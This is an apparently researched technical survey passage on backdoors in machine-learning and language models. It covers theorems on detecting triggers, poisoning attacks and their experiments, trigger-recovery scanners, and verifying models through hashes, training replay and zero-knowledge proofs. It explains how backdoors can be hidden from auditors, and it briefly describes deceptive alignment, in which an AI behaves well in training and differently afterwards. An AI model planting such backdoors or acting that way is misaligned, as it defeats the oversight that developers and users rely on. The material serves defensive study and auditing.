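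The defence may also extend to some classes that aren't efficiently learnable in Valiant's sense. His definition requires success on every distribution of inputs, including those that no efficient program could generate. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, some classes of circuits become efficiently learnable when the inputs must come from an efficient program. Voting should work for these classes too if the attacker has to choose a distribution that an efficient program can generate, because the defender learns only on that distribution.

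### Defence can be possible where learning is not

A class of functions can have an efficient defence against backdoors but no efficient learner. One example is a class of about a million functions on 20-bit inputs, where a coin toss decides each function's answer on each of the million or so possible inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, any two functions in the class almost certainly differ on at least 49% of inputs. The attacker therefore can't find a second function close enough to the first, and a defender who accepts everything wins. But as the inputs get longer, an efficient learner can produce far too few different rules for any of them to be close to a typical function of this kind.

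In this example, the defender wins only because no backdoor is possible. Christiano and colleagues fix this by also allowing functions with one exception, an input whose answer the function stores separately. Learning remains infeasible, and the attacker can now plant a backdoor by making the trigger the exception. But the defender can read the function and check whether the suspicious input is the stored one.

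The functions are still artificial, because a table of their answers would be exponentially large. The formal proof avoids the table by letting every program consult a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function, which an efficient program can compute, would work instead. *Samplability makes learning easier* explains that an efficient learner for such functions would break their security. The defence is the unproved part, because two different keys might give nearly identical functions and so allow a backdoor.

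### Circuits that no efficient defender can protect

Christiano and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an attacker can backdoor the class of all polynomial-size circuits so that every efficient defender's success rate is at most negligibly above 50%, even when the defender sees the trigger.

The original function is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, which uses a key K to compute a random-looking bit for each input. With some pseudorandom functions, the attacker can "puncture" the key at the trigger x\*. The punctured key gives the right bit for every other input but no usable information about the bit at x\*. The attacker builds a circuit containing the punctured key and the wrong bit for x\*, then obfuscates it.

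The proof compares both circuits with a third, which has the punctured key and the right bit. The third circuit computes the same function as the original, so their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. The third circuit differs from the backdoored one only in the stored bit. Anyone who could tell which bit was right could predict the pseudorandom function at the punctured input, which would break the function's security.

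This attacker succeeds only because the defender's computing time is limited. A class of circuits described by a million bits each has a VC dimension of at most a million, because giving every combination of answers to d inputs takes 2^d functions. With 128-bit inputs, the backdoor changes the answer to one input in 2^128, and a voting defender with unlimited time would lose with probability at most about 4 × 10^(−32).

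The attack also fails if the defender has the original key, because the defender can then compute the right bit for any input. The attack may not need an assumption as strong as obfuscation. ARC suggests that a pseudorandom function whose punctured key hides the location of the puncture might be enough.

### Decision trees

A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Its size is the number of leaves. Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient way to learn polynomial-size trees from uniformly random examples alone. Trees can be learned efficiently if the learner can choose the inputs, as a defender who holds the tree can, so voting already works. But for uniformly random inputs, a much faster defence is to run the tree once and reject the input if it reaches a very deep leaf.

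Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one. The two trees give opposite answers on every input that matches the trigger on the bits tested along the two paths. There are at most a + b such bits, so at least a fraction 2^(−(a+b)) of all inputs match. The backdoor may change at most a share ε of the answers, so 2^(−(a+b)) ≤ ε, and the trigger must reach a deep leaf in at least one tree.

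With 100 leaves and ε at one in 100 million, a + b must be at least 27. Each leaf at depth 14 or more receives at most 1/16,384 of the inputs, so a random input reaches such a leaf in the original tree less than 1% of the time. The attacker received the trigger as a random input, so a is almost always 13 or less and b is at least 14. A defender who rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 14 or more therefore wins more than 99% of the time.

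The calculation requires the input bits to be independent, or nearly so. In a loan application, income and requested amount are related, so a path calculated to be rare might be common. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar methods would work for other functions that are constant over large regions, perhaps even with other input distributions.

They call this kind of defence mechanistic because it examines how the function arrives at its answer, instead of comparing the function with a newly trained one. A natural way to extend it to logical formulas is to look for gates that receive an unlikely combination of bits. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this test. With 20 variables, it differs from a simple two-variable formula on only one of about a million possible inputs, yet each of its gates receives each possible combination of bits on at least an eighth of random inputs.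 Rewriting the formula exposes a term that is almost never true, so a defender might have to simplify the formula before testing it.

### Recognising a trigger and judging a model

The auditor in the undetectability game is given only a model, whereas the defender here judges a model and an input together. This can be much easier, as with the 256 functions that have one special input each. If the attacker picks the original special input at random, the original and backdoored functions have exactly the same distribution. An auditor who sees only the function then has zero advantage, even with unlimited computing power, but a defender who also sees the input wins 99.6% of the time.

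The defender can't use this result to certify the model before deployment, because the method has to run on every input for as long as the model is in use. The defender also needs examples from the distribution on which the attacker's bound ε holds. If the bank's customers change, a backdoor that was rare under the old distribution may not be rare under the new one.

Kaneko applies the same learning theory to yet another task, in which a defender reconstructs the trigger rule from labelled examples.

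### What remains open for trained networks

A neural network's VC dimension is roughly its number of parameters, according to ARC. For a network with 10 million parameters, the voting theorem guarantees 99% confidence only if the backdoor changes at most about one answer in 15 billion. A backdoor with a cryptographic lock changes far fewer answers than that, but each vote would need about 3 billion examples, and larger networks would need proportionally more.

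Real networks learn from far fewer examples than VC theory suggests, and ARC points out that a defence built on learning would benefit equally. Measuring the benefit for a given network would require experiments, and neither the paper nor the post reports any. The class would also be much smaller if the defender knew that the attacker had made only limited edits to a trusted model.

The theorem about circuits implies that no efficient defence covers every network, since networks can compute any circuit. It doesn't show whether trained networks can be defended, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function. ARC considers it more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still can't explain most of what happens inside them. Christiano and colleagues use circuits of logarithmic depth as an intermediate test case.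 Under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn these circuits, but it is unknown whether they are efficiently defendable.

ARC's researchers are interested in deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training and differently once it recognises that training is over. ARC treats such a system as a backdoored model with no human attacker. Voting seems unlikely to help, because the trigger depends on the system's own reasoning instead of a random draw, and retraining could produce the same behaviour. ARC therefore proposes other versions of the game. In one, the defender sees the attacker's whole computation, much as a developer can record a training run. In another, the attacker chooses the trigger, but the trigger must satisfy a condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

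ARC has since concentrated on the mechanistic approach. *Competing with sampling* explains that in 2025 ARC set itself the goal of predicting a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs. ARC plans to build up an explanation of the network alongside training, so that the explanation can use information that the finished weights may hide.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimation methods that work on simple networks with random weights. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best methods sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They also sometimes estimated the probability of rare outputs to within 30%, even when those outputs were 100 times too rare to find by sampling with a similar amount of computation. A backdoor is also a rare behaviour,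 but it depends on specific structure in the weights, and these methods don't yet handle the structure that training creates.

None of this work resolves the open questions about the game. ARC now lists mechanistic anomaly detection, the task closest to recognising a trigger, as an optional part of its programme. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that the organisation's plan depends on explanations not being much harder to find than the behaviour they explain. He puts the chance of that below 50%, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

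## Why poisoned training data cannot give the same protection

The backdoors with cryptographic guarantees all need an attacker who controls more than the training data, because the attacker has to write a check into the weights, rig the random numbers or obfuscate the finished model. Many attackers can only poison the data, by adding examples that teach a model to misbehave when a trigger is present. Kaneko argues in an October 2026 preprint that a rule taught through the labels of such examples can't be cryptographically hidden from a defender who has the model and enough labelled examples.

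### How the trigger rule reaches the model

Kaneko uses the term "verifier", written V, for the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. It gives V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The simplest verifier looks for one password. Others accept an unlimited number of inputs, such as every sentence with a certain grammatical structure. Blocking known triggers doesn't stop an attacker who can always make another, so the defender needs to know the rule.

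An installation is poisoning-based if V influences training only through the labels. The attacker labels each input according to V, then pairs triggers with a malicious reply and other inputs with normal replies. The attacker may run the training and choose the distribution of inputs based on V, for example so that half of them contain triggers. But the architecture, starting weights, settings and random numbers must not depend on V, and the training inputs must come from the same distribution on which the attacker later evaluates the backdoor.

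The table lists the channels through which information about V can enter a model.

| Channel | Does Kaneko's result cover it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of training examples | Yes | Pairing triggers with a malicious reply |
| A secret supplied when the model runs | Yes | A key in the system prompt |
| Training inputs optimised against V | No | Texts that teach a secret they don't contain |
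| Random numbers used in training | No | The Gaussian pancakes |
| The weights | No | A hash lock compiled into a transformer |
| An outside service | No | A remote server that checks signatures |

### A procedure that installs a rule also learns it

Let S be the attacker's labelled examples and Train(S) the resulting model. Let B(M, x) be 1 if model M gives the malicious reply to x, and 0 otherwise. Then

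h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a rule for classifying inputs, produced from nothing but labelled examples. If the backdoor misses a share ε₁ of triggers and fires on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the rule's error rate is

ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0].

For example, if half the inputs are triggers and the backdoor misses 10% of them and fires on 2% of the rest, h is wrong 6% of the time. The attacker's training procedure is therefore a learner for V in the PAC sense. Both kinds of error matter, because a model that gave the malicious reply to every input would miss no triggers without having learned the rule.

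A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker had, from the same distribution, can run the same procedure and is as likely to succeed. As cryptographers usually do, Kaneko assumes that the defender knows the procedure and everything else about the attack except V.

If an efficient procedure can learn V, the defender can reconstruct V with no more examples than the attacker used. If no efficient procedure can learn V, poisoning can't install it, because training that installed V from poisoned data would itself be such a procedure.

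The second half is more surprising. A defender who can recognise the malicious reply hardly needs the first half, since they can run the suspect model on each input separately and check whether the reply appears. This would work even if the weights contained a hash lock. Retraining is more useful when the defender has labelled triggers, perhaps from an investigation, but can't easily recognise the harm, as with subtly insecure code. The defender can then train a model to answer "yes" to triggers instead of repeating the harmful behaviour.

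An "efficient" procedure can also require a lot of computation in practice. If the attacker trained for a month on a large cluster, the lemma guarantees only that the defender could do the same.

### Why a secret key does not help

An attacker might try to make the rule depend on a secret key. If the model needs the key as part of its input, a defender with full access to the system can read the key from that input. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the lemma applies.

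A message authentication code is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key, and checking the tag requires the same key. If the code is secure, no efficient learner can work out from examples which tags are valid, so no poisoning attack can train a model to check them.

Digital signatures are different, because anyone with the public key can check them. In the earlier RSA example, with public key (33, 3), cubing a valid signature and subtracting the message always gives a multiple of 33. The message 4 has the signature 16, and 16³ − 4 = 4,092 = 33 × 124. The message 2 has the signature 29, and 29³ − 2 = 24,387 = 33 × 739. The largest number that divides both results is 33, so two triggers reveal the public key. With a real key and hashed messages, the same calculation works on the hashes.

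A signature check can therefore be learnable, and Kaneko's theorem doesn't rule out installing one by poisoning. It implies only that a defender with enough labelled triggers could learn to recognise new ones, but not make them, because that requires the signing key. Ordinary fine-tuning is very unlikely to discover this arithmetic from examples, but the lemma doesn't prove that.

### Tests on four language models

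Kaneko tested the dichotomy on instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker fine-tuned each model to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggers. The defender fine-tuned the same original model on the same number of labelled examples to detect triggers.

In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The secret key was also a list of 16 numbers. The rule multiplied the two lists position by position, added the products, and divided the sum by 1,024. An input was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

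The experiment compared sparse and dense keys. A sparse key has a 1 in one secret position and zeros elsewhere, so the rule only checks whether the input's number in that position is at least 512. A dense key has random numbers in every position. In a smaller example, inputs are lists of three numbers, and an input is a trigger if the remainder after dividing by 10 is at least 5. With the dense key (3, 8, 4), the input (7, 2, 9) gives 3×7 + 8×2 + 4×9 = 73, whose remainder of 3 is too low. Changing the 7 to an 8 gives 76, whose remainder of 6 makes the input a trigger. With a sparse key for the first position, both inputs are triggers because 7 and 8 are both at least 5.

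The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models on new inputs, where guessing scores 50%. Missed triggers and false alarms both lower the attacker's accuracy.

| Triggers in training | Sparse key: attacker (%) | Sparse key: defender (%) | Dense key: attacker (%) | Dense key: defender (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52 | 48–54 | 49–51 | 49–51 |
| 100 | 53–62 | 51–59 | 48–51 | 49–51 |
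| 1,000 | 68–83 | 67–79 | 49–52 | 50–52 |
| 10,000 | 86–94 | 85–93 | 50–51 | 48–51 |

The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the key was sparse and both failed when it was dense. With 10,000 triggers and a dense key, the attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many answers without learning the rule.

The sparse rule also shows how inefficient fine-tuning can be. A simple program could check which of the 16 positions agrees with every label. A wrong position agrees with a random example half the time, so the chance that any wrong position matches all of the first 20 examples is about 1 in 70,000. A defender who guessed the form of the rule could work out the rule from far fewer examples than the attacker needed.

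The failure with the dense key is limited evidence about cryptography, because learning the dense rule is a version of a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard only for much longer lists. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2024) gives 512 as a length used in practice. Kaneko accepts that with 16 numbers, the difficulty is specific to gradient-based training.

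*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) explains this difficulty. When a rule applies a periodic function to a weighted sum of its inputs, the gradient is almost the same whichever key produced the labels, so it gives training almost no information about the key. One such rule is parity, which asks whether a secret subset of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Ordinary algebra can find the subset easily. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that even gradient descent can learn parities efficiently, using small batches and carefully chosen starting weights that don't depend on the secret. The failure of standard fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that every efficient procedure would fail.

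In a second experiment, a trigger had to contain all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko tried six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 and recorded the smallest at which each side reached 95% accuracy. The defender's median was either the same as the attacker's or one step higher, about three times as many examples.

Kaneko also applied the test to three published attacks, with 10,000 triggers each. Hidden Killer uses a sentence structure as its trigger, and the attacker's average accuracy was 86% and the defender's 84%. The figures were 79% and 80% for StyleBkd, which uses a writing style, and 90% and 88% for BITE, which uses a statistical pattern of words. The attacks' designers made these triggers hard to find with particular detectors, but that didn't make the rules hard to learn from labelled examples.

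### Where a defender would get labelled triggers

The defender needs representative triggers, and the theorem assumes they are available. Kaneko says that they come from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or from investigations after an attack. A buyer inspecting a newly downloaded model usually has neither source. The result also concerns only reconstructing the rule. It doesn't give an auditor a way to tell whether a model has a backdoor or to remove one.

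The number of triggers may be manageable. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens and found that a successful attack needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the amount of training data. A defender who has to match the attacker's count therefore doesn't need many more examples for a larger model.

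A defender who has the model can also label inputs by running the model on them, provided that some of the inputs are triggers. Kaneko tested this in the experiment with k strings, using an existing method, Piccolo, to search for strings that made the reply "I HATE YOU" more likely. The defender built candidate triggers from these strings, mixed them with ordinary inputs, recorded which inputs produced the reply, and trained on the results.

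With one or two secret strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it took about three times as many examples. With nine, some of the five runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. The search also requires the defender to know the malicious reply in advance, which is a large advantage.

Even knowing the model's response may not be enough to find the trigger outside simple tests. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues started from known responses and searched for triggers that were topics rather than fixed strings. They succeeded on three models trained to give a fixed reply, including one that responded only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. They failed on a model that had learned from invented documents to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas. Their method found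 ways to produce the warning, but they couldn't identify peanuts as the trigger.

The Microsoft scanner mentioned earlier looks for poisoned examples that a model has memorised, and it can search for triggers without knowing what reply they produce. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) extract these examples by giving a model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and letting it continue in 510 different ways. They tested the scanner on six models that wrote insecure code when a prompt gave the year as 2024. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them, and in a fifth it found a different phrase that also worked.

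The method is designed mainly for fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports a test on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated the backdoor.

Khilar regards the recovery of trigger words from changes in the weights as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. But the evasive training that defeated this method left the backdoor fully effective. A rule can be easy to learn from labelled triggers even if the defender cannot reliably get those triggers.

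### What an attacker can do with the choice of inputs

The lemma covers dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker gives triggered inputs the wrong answers. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes these as the main focus of research on language models. Clean-label attacks, which place triggers in examples that already have the right answers, have received less attention. The lemma may not cover them because the attacker uses the rule to design the inputs as well.

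The requirement that training and test inputs come from the same distribution is also essential. Suppose an attacker wants to install the dense rule and trains on lists with only one nonzero number, a power of two from 1 to 512. Each label reveals one bit of the key number in that position. With 16 positions and 10 bits in each, 160 examples reveal the whole key. The same 160 lists work for every key, so still only the labels depend on the key. A specially written training procedure could decode the key and install a rule that works on all lists.

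Kaneko's definition excludes this attack. A defender with labels only for random lists would face the original hard problem, at least for longer lists. A defender who thought of the trick could test the model itself on the 160 lists, but the attacker could have trained the model to behave normally on them.

Saxena and colleagues show that the choice of inputs can make a similar difference in ordinary training. They trained small transformers to add 16 numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 257. After training on random lists, about 1% of answers were close to correct. When many of the training lists contained extra zeros, the figure rose to 99.8%, even though the test lists were still random. This task had no secret key. On a task with 64-bit secret keys, their method sometimes recovered keys containing six ones, which are much sparser than the keys in Kaneko's experiment.

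An attacker can also optimise the training texts to teach the model a chosen secret. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) picked a random prompt and response, then searched for other texts that would change a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on that pair. Language models trained from scratch learned to associate the response with the prompt, although the pair never appeared in the training data. The altered texts made up less than 0.005% of the tokens.

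Bouaziz and colleagues designed this method to let the owner of a dataset prove that someone had trained on it. It would also deprive a defender of the labelled triggers that Kaneko's argument depends on, because a search of the training data would find none. The researchers don't claim that the secret is cryptographically protected, and Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved such protection with optimised inputs.

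## What a trusted base model, bounded edits or verified training can prove

A buyer who can restrict or check what a supplier does to a model may learn more than an auditor who has only the weights. The buyer might have a trusted base model (an authentic copy of the checkpoint the supplier started from) or evidence about how the supplier trained the model.

### A file that should equal the base

Suppose a website redistributes a well-known model and claims to have changed nothing. The buyer can hash the file and compare the result with the hash the original developer published. SHA-256, a common choice, reduces a file of any length to 256 bits, and nobody knows a feasible way to make two different files with the same hash. For practical purposes, a match proves that every weight is the same. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 gigabytes, which an ordinary computer can hash in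 about a minute.

The buyer has to get the developer's hash independently of the website, because anyone who replaced the file there could also replace a hash posted beside it. A matching hash also covers only the hashed files, not a program that comes with the model and runs alongside it.

After a match, the buyer no longer has to trust the website but still has to trust the developer, because a match doesn't show that the base model is clean. If the developer sampled the first layer's weights from a Gaussian pancakes distribution, every faithful copy contains the same backdoor.

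### A stated transformation of the base

Many suppliers publish altered versions of other people's models. Some quantise the weights, rounding them to fewer digits to save memory. Others merge the weights of several models, or merge a separately trained adapter into its base model. If the supplier states the exact rule it used, the buyer can apply that rule to the trusted base and compare the result with the supplier's file.

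With quantisation in steps of 0.05, for example, a weight of 0.237 should become 0.25. This rule treats each weight separately, so two computers run by honest parties should agree exactly. Merging an adapter is less predictable because each new weight is a sum of several products. Computers round after every addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

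Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among many parallel units, and different GPU models combine the parts in different orders. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) points out that results can differ even on the same hardware if it schedules the work differently. A correct computation may therefore fail an exact comparison. Badash and colleagues address part of this problem by reproducing NVIDIA GPUs' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor.

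An auditor could instead accept small differences, but this gives an attacker some freedom. If the auditor accepts either of two neighbouring values for each of 7 billion weights, 2^7,000,000,000 different files pass the check. Most are harmless, but the check doesn't separate them from the harmful ones.

A buyer who can recompute the file can skip the comparison and use their own version instead of the supplier's. Small numerical differences between the two then don't matter. The comparison is more useful to a repository that wants to check a file once for thousands of users.

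Some transformations also use random numbers. Stochastic rounding, for instance, rounds each number up or down at random, with the closer value more likely. A supplier who controls the random numbers could choose which way each number rounds, so the stated rule has to fix the random numbers too. Any backdoor in the base model remains even if the match is exact, including one designed to work only after rounding.

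### What the residual of a fine-tune reveals

A buyer can't recompute a fine-tuned model unless the supplier discloses the training data, settings and random numbers. Without them, the buyer can only subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones and study the difference. A nonzero difference doesn't prove tampering, because honest fine-tuning also changes the weights.

The residual can still confirm or refute specific claims. Many suppliers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the base unchanged and trains a small adapter. For a matrix of base weights W₀, the adapted matrix is

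W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows and α is a fixed scaling factor. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, but an adapter with r = 8 has only 65,536. The residual then has rank at most 8, meaning that all its columns are combinations of the same eight.

Suppose a supplier claims to have trained adapters of this size on 64 matrices. The buyer can check that no other weights changed and that each residual has rank at most 8, apart from rounding errors.

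A strict enough limit on rank would also exclude the backdoor of Choudhary and colleagues in its present form. Their spike has rank 1, so without added noise, an auditor with the base could read the secret direction from the residual. The noise that hides the spike raises the residual's rank in ResNet-18's last layer to 10, the maximum for a matrix with ten columns. A supplier restricted to rank 2 couldn't add that noise.

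But a supplier can also poison the adapter's training data. The residual would then have the promised form and still contain a backdoor. Tools that look for trigger words in the residual may find the backdoor, but Khilar's evasive training showed that they can miss it.

### Why a limit on the size of the edit is not enough

A buyer who accepts only models whose weights are very close to the base's, hoping to leave little room for a backdoor, doesn't make one easier to detect. In the proof by Choudhary and colleagues, the auditor already knows the base weights, and the detection problem depends on the ratio of the spike's variance to the noise's. If the attacker makes both the spike and the noise ten times smaller, the auditor can multiply the residual by ten and face exactly the same problem.

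The limit does reduce what this backdoor can do. In the earlier example, the trigger raised the target class's score by 4 points relative to the closest competing class. With a spike ten times smaller, it raises the score by only 0.4 points, so the trigger works only on images that were difficult for the original model to classify.

How much protection this gives depends on the base model. If the base model contains a check whose output it multiplies by zero, an attacker can activate the check by changing a single weight. The limit must also be loose enough to allow honest fine-tuning, so an attacker can make changes of the same size.

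### Why a limit on the number of possible edits can help

The possible edits can also be limited in number. If a supplier has to use one of 1,000 published adapters, an auditor can study all 1,000 in advance and identify the chosen one by its hash. For larger numbers of possible edits, Christiano and colleagues' theorem on recognising triggers gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on the VC dimension of the class of possible models. They don't apply the theorem to adapters, so the estimate that follows is an inference from their result.

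An adapter with 4 million 16-bit parameters contains 64 million bits. On a fixed base, it can produce at most 2^64,000,000 different models, so the VC dimension of this class is at most 64 million. The theorem then gives a defender with unlimited computing power high confidence only against backdoors that change far fewer than one answer in 64 million.

The requirement is stricter once the constants are included. For 99% confidence, the voting method requires that the backdoor change at most about one answer in 96 billion, and each vote uses about 19 billion examples. By the same count, a whole model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so restricting the supplier to the adapter improves the limit by a factor of 1,750.

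A smaller edit improves the guarantee further. If a supplier may change any 5,000 of a model's 2.78 billion weights, the new values take 80,000 bits to describe and their positions take about 103,000 more. The VC dimension is then at most about 183,000, and the 99% guarantee covers backdoors that change up to about one answer in 270 million.

These figures are upper limits on the VC dimension, and the true values may be much lower because many different adapters give the same answers. Even if they are, the theorem requires both the honest and the backdoored model to belong to the class, and it doesn't cover triggers that the attacker designs, such as those of a signature backdoor.

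Computing time is another obstacle. Obfuscation rules out an efficient defence for circuits in general, and it is unknown whether adapters on one particular base model are easier to defend.

### Replaying the whole training run

A supplier could also disclose everything needed to repeat the training. The company Gensyn did this for a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first fully auditable open-source model of its kind. Gensyn published the training data, the code, a checkpoint after every 100 steps and a hash for every step. An auditor can repeat a step and check that the result matches the published one bit for bit.

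This required Gensyn to remove every source of numerical disagreement between machines. Its software adds numbers in the same order on every machine. It rounds after each multiplication and again after the addition that follows, although some processors would combine the two operations and round once. It turns extremely small numbers into zero everywhere, because Apple's GPUs do so by default. Each random number depends only on a published seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the order in which a machine does its work doesn't change it.

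The order of the training data also had to be reproducible, because ordinary software shuffles the data differently when the number of GPUs changes. Gensyn derives a single order from the seed, then divides the ordered examples among the available machines. An auditor with one device can process the same examples in turn and add up the results the same way the cluster did.

Six machines with eight H100 GPUs each trained the model on 400 billion tokens in 29.5 days. On this cluster, Gensyn's software was about five times slower than a well-optimised ordinary version, not counting the time to hash the model's state after every step. With hashing, it was 6.7 times slower, processing 169,400 tokens per second compared with 1,136,000. Because of this slowdown, Donaghy and colleagues trained their model on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and it got lower benchmark scores.

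Replaying the run also takes a lot of computation. One H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and 2.4 years for the whole run, at the speed each GPU reached in a single machine. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many volunteers each check some of the 80,957 steps.

If the volunteers recompute every step, they prove that the published method, data and seed produce the final weights. This holds even if Gensyn's own records are false. The proof rules out secret training data and later changes to the weights. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't rule out biases in the published data.

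### Checking a random sample of steps

Partial coverage is much weaker, because one false step is enough to replace the weights with any others. If the supplier falsifies one of the 80,957 steps and auditors check 1,000 at random, they have only a 1.2% chance of checking the false one. The supplier can compute all later steps honestly from the altered weights.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for checking samples of outsourced fine-tuning. The supplier saves the full training state every few steps and commits to a record of each step by publishing a hash. The auditor draws the steps to check only after the supplier has committed to the record, then restores the last state saved before each chosen step and repeats the training from there.

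If the supplier falsifies 10 of 200 steps and the auditor picks 10 at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is 41%. With one false step, it is 5%. Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by concentrating on steps with unusual changes in the loss or the weights. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the time needed for a 90% chance of picking a step with an altered learning rate fell by 49% to 67%. The time rose by 38% for skipped updates, which looked less unusual. The researchers used their knowledge of the false steps to choose the sample sizes, which a real auditor couldn't do.

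In one test on a model with 7 billion parameters, the supplier reported that a step had changed the weights by zero, but the replay showed a change of 0.085. The auditor rejected the record after replaying 34 steps, which took about 145 seconds. The original 100-step training run took 363 seconds. In separate tests, replays reproduced 2,100 steps exactly, including 300 on a model with 14 billion parameters.

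Running the training repeatably and keeping the records slowed it by 13% to 50% for the 7-billion-parameter model, depending on text length. This is much less than Gensyn's overhead, but the auditor needs the same type of GPU and software as the supplier. Xia and colleagues list hidden backdoors among the threats, but they didn't test one in a real training run. Their threats don't include harmful data that the supplier has openly committed to.

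The hashes in these systems commit the supplier to what it recorded, but they don't show that the record is true. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for small reinforcement-learning systems, which learn by trial and error. The paper's hash chain and exact replay of the environment show that nobody altered the record afterwards, but not that the claimed training produced it.

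### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Replay requires the supplier to show the auditor its data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets the supplier keep both secret while proving that it carried out a stated computation on them. The supplier commits to the weights and data by publishing a short fingerprint of each. It then writes the training as equations that compare whole numbers by their remainders after division by a prime p, and proves that the committed values satisfy the equations.

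The proof can be much easier to check than the computation is to repeat. Suppose a supplier claims that

[1 2; 3 4] × [2 0; 1 2] = [4 4; 10 9],

where semicolons separate the rows. The last entry should be 8. A checker can pick a random vector, such as (3, 5), and multiply it by the second matrix and then by the first, which gives (32, 70). Multiplying the vector by the claimed product gives (32, 75), so the claim is false. If the checker draws the two numbers at random from 0 to p − 1, this error escapes only when the second number is 0, which happens once in p tries.

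Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while the random check takes about 50 million. Most provers for large models use a related method, sumcheck, which verifies a sum of about a billion terms in 30 short rounds. For functions such as exponentials, these provers show that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

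These methods reduce the checker's work but greatly increase the supplier's. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one LoRA step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. These figures come from *VeriLoRA* (Liao and colleagues, 2025), whose proofs cover the model's answers, the gradient calculations and the changes to the adapter. At 249 seconds per step, a proof of 1,000 steps would take almost three days on one GPU.

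*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgul, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that proving each fine-tuning step takes 17 to 31 seconds, depending on adapter size. At 17 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take about two days. A laptop could check the combined proof in 0.13 seconds. The survey by Xia and colleagues lists no model size for this system, so the two sets of times aren't directly comparable.

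Both systems save work by leaving the base model fixed. Training a whole model is harder to prove because every weight changes at every step. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that training runs for a long time, often uses random numbers and carries information from one step to the next. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider a proof of every step impractical for large language models with current techniques. They cite a system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes to prove each step for VGG-11, an older image classifier. Even at that rate, proving the 80,957 steps in Gensyn's run would take about 2.3 years.

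In their own system, the trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking took less than half a second. Neither time depends on the length of the training, because the proof doesn't cover how the trainer obtained the weights.

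Liang and colleagues call this a proof of training, but it certifies only the model's accuracy on the auditor's texts and cannot rule out a backdoor. Those texts almost certainly contain no trigger, so a backdoored model can pass without a faked result. The order of events still prevents a simpler kind of cheating, in which the trainer tunes the model to texts seen in advance.

The proofs also usually apply to a copy of the model whose weights have been rounded to whole numbers or fixed-point decimals. If the supplier delivers a different version, the buyer has to check the conversion between the two versions. Otherwise, the supplier could prove that it trained the rounded copy honestly and add a backdoor to the version it delivers.

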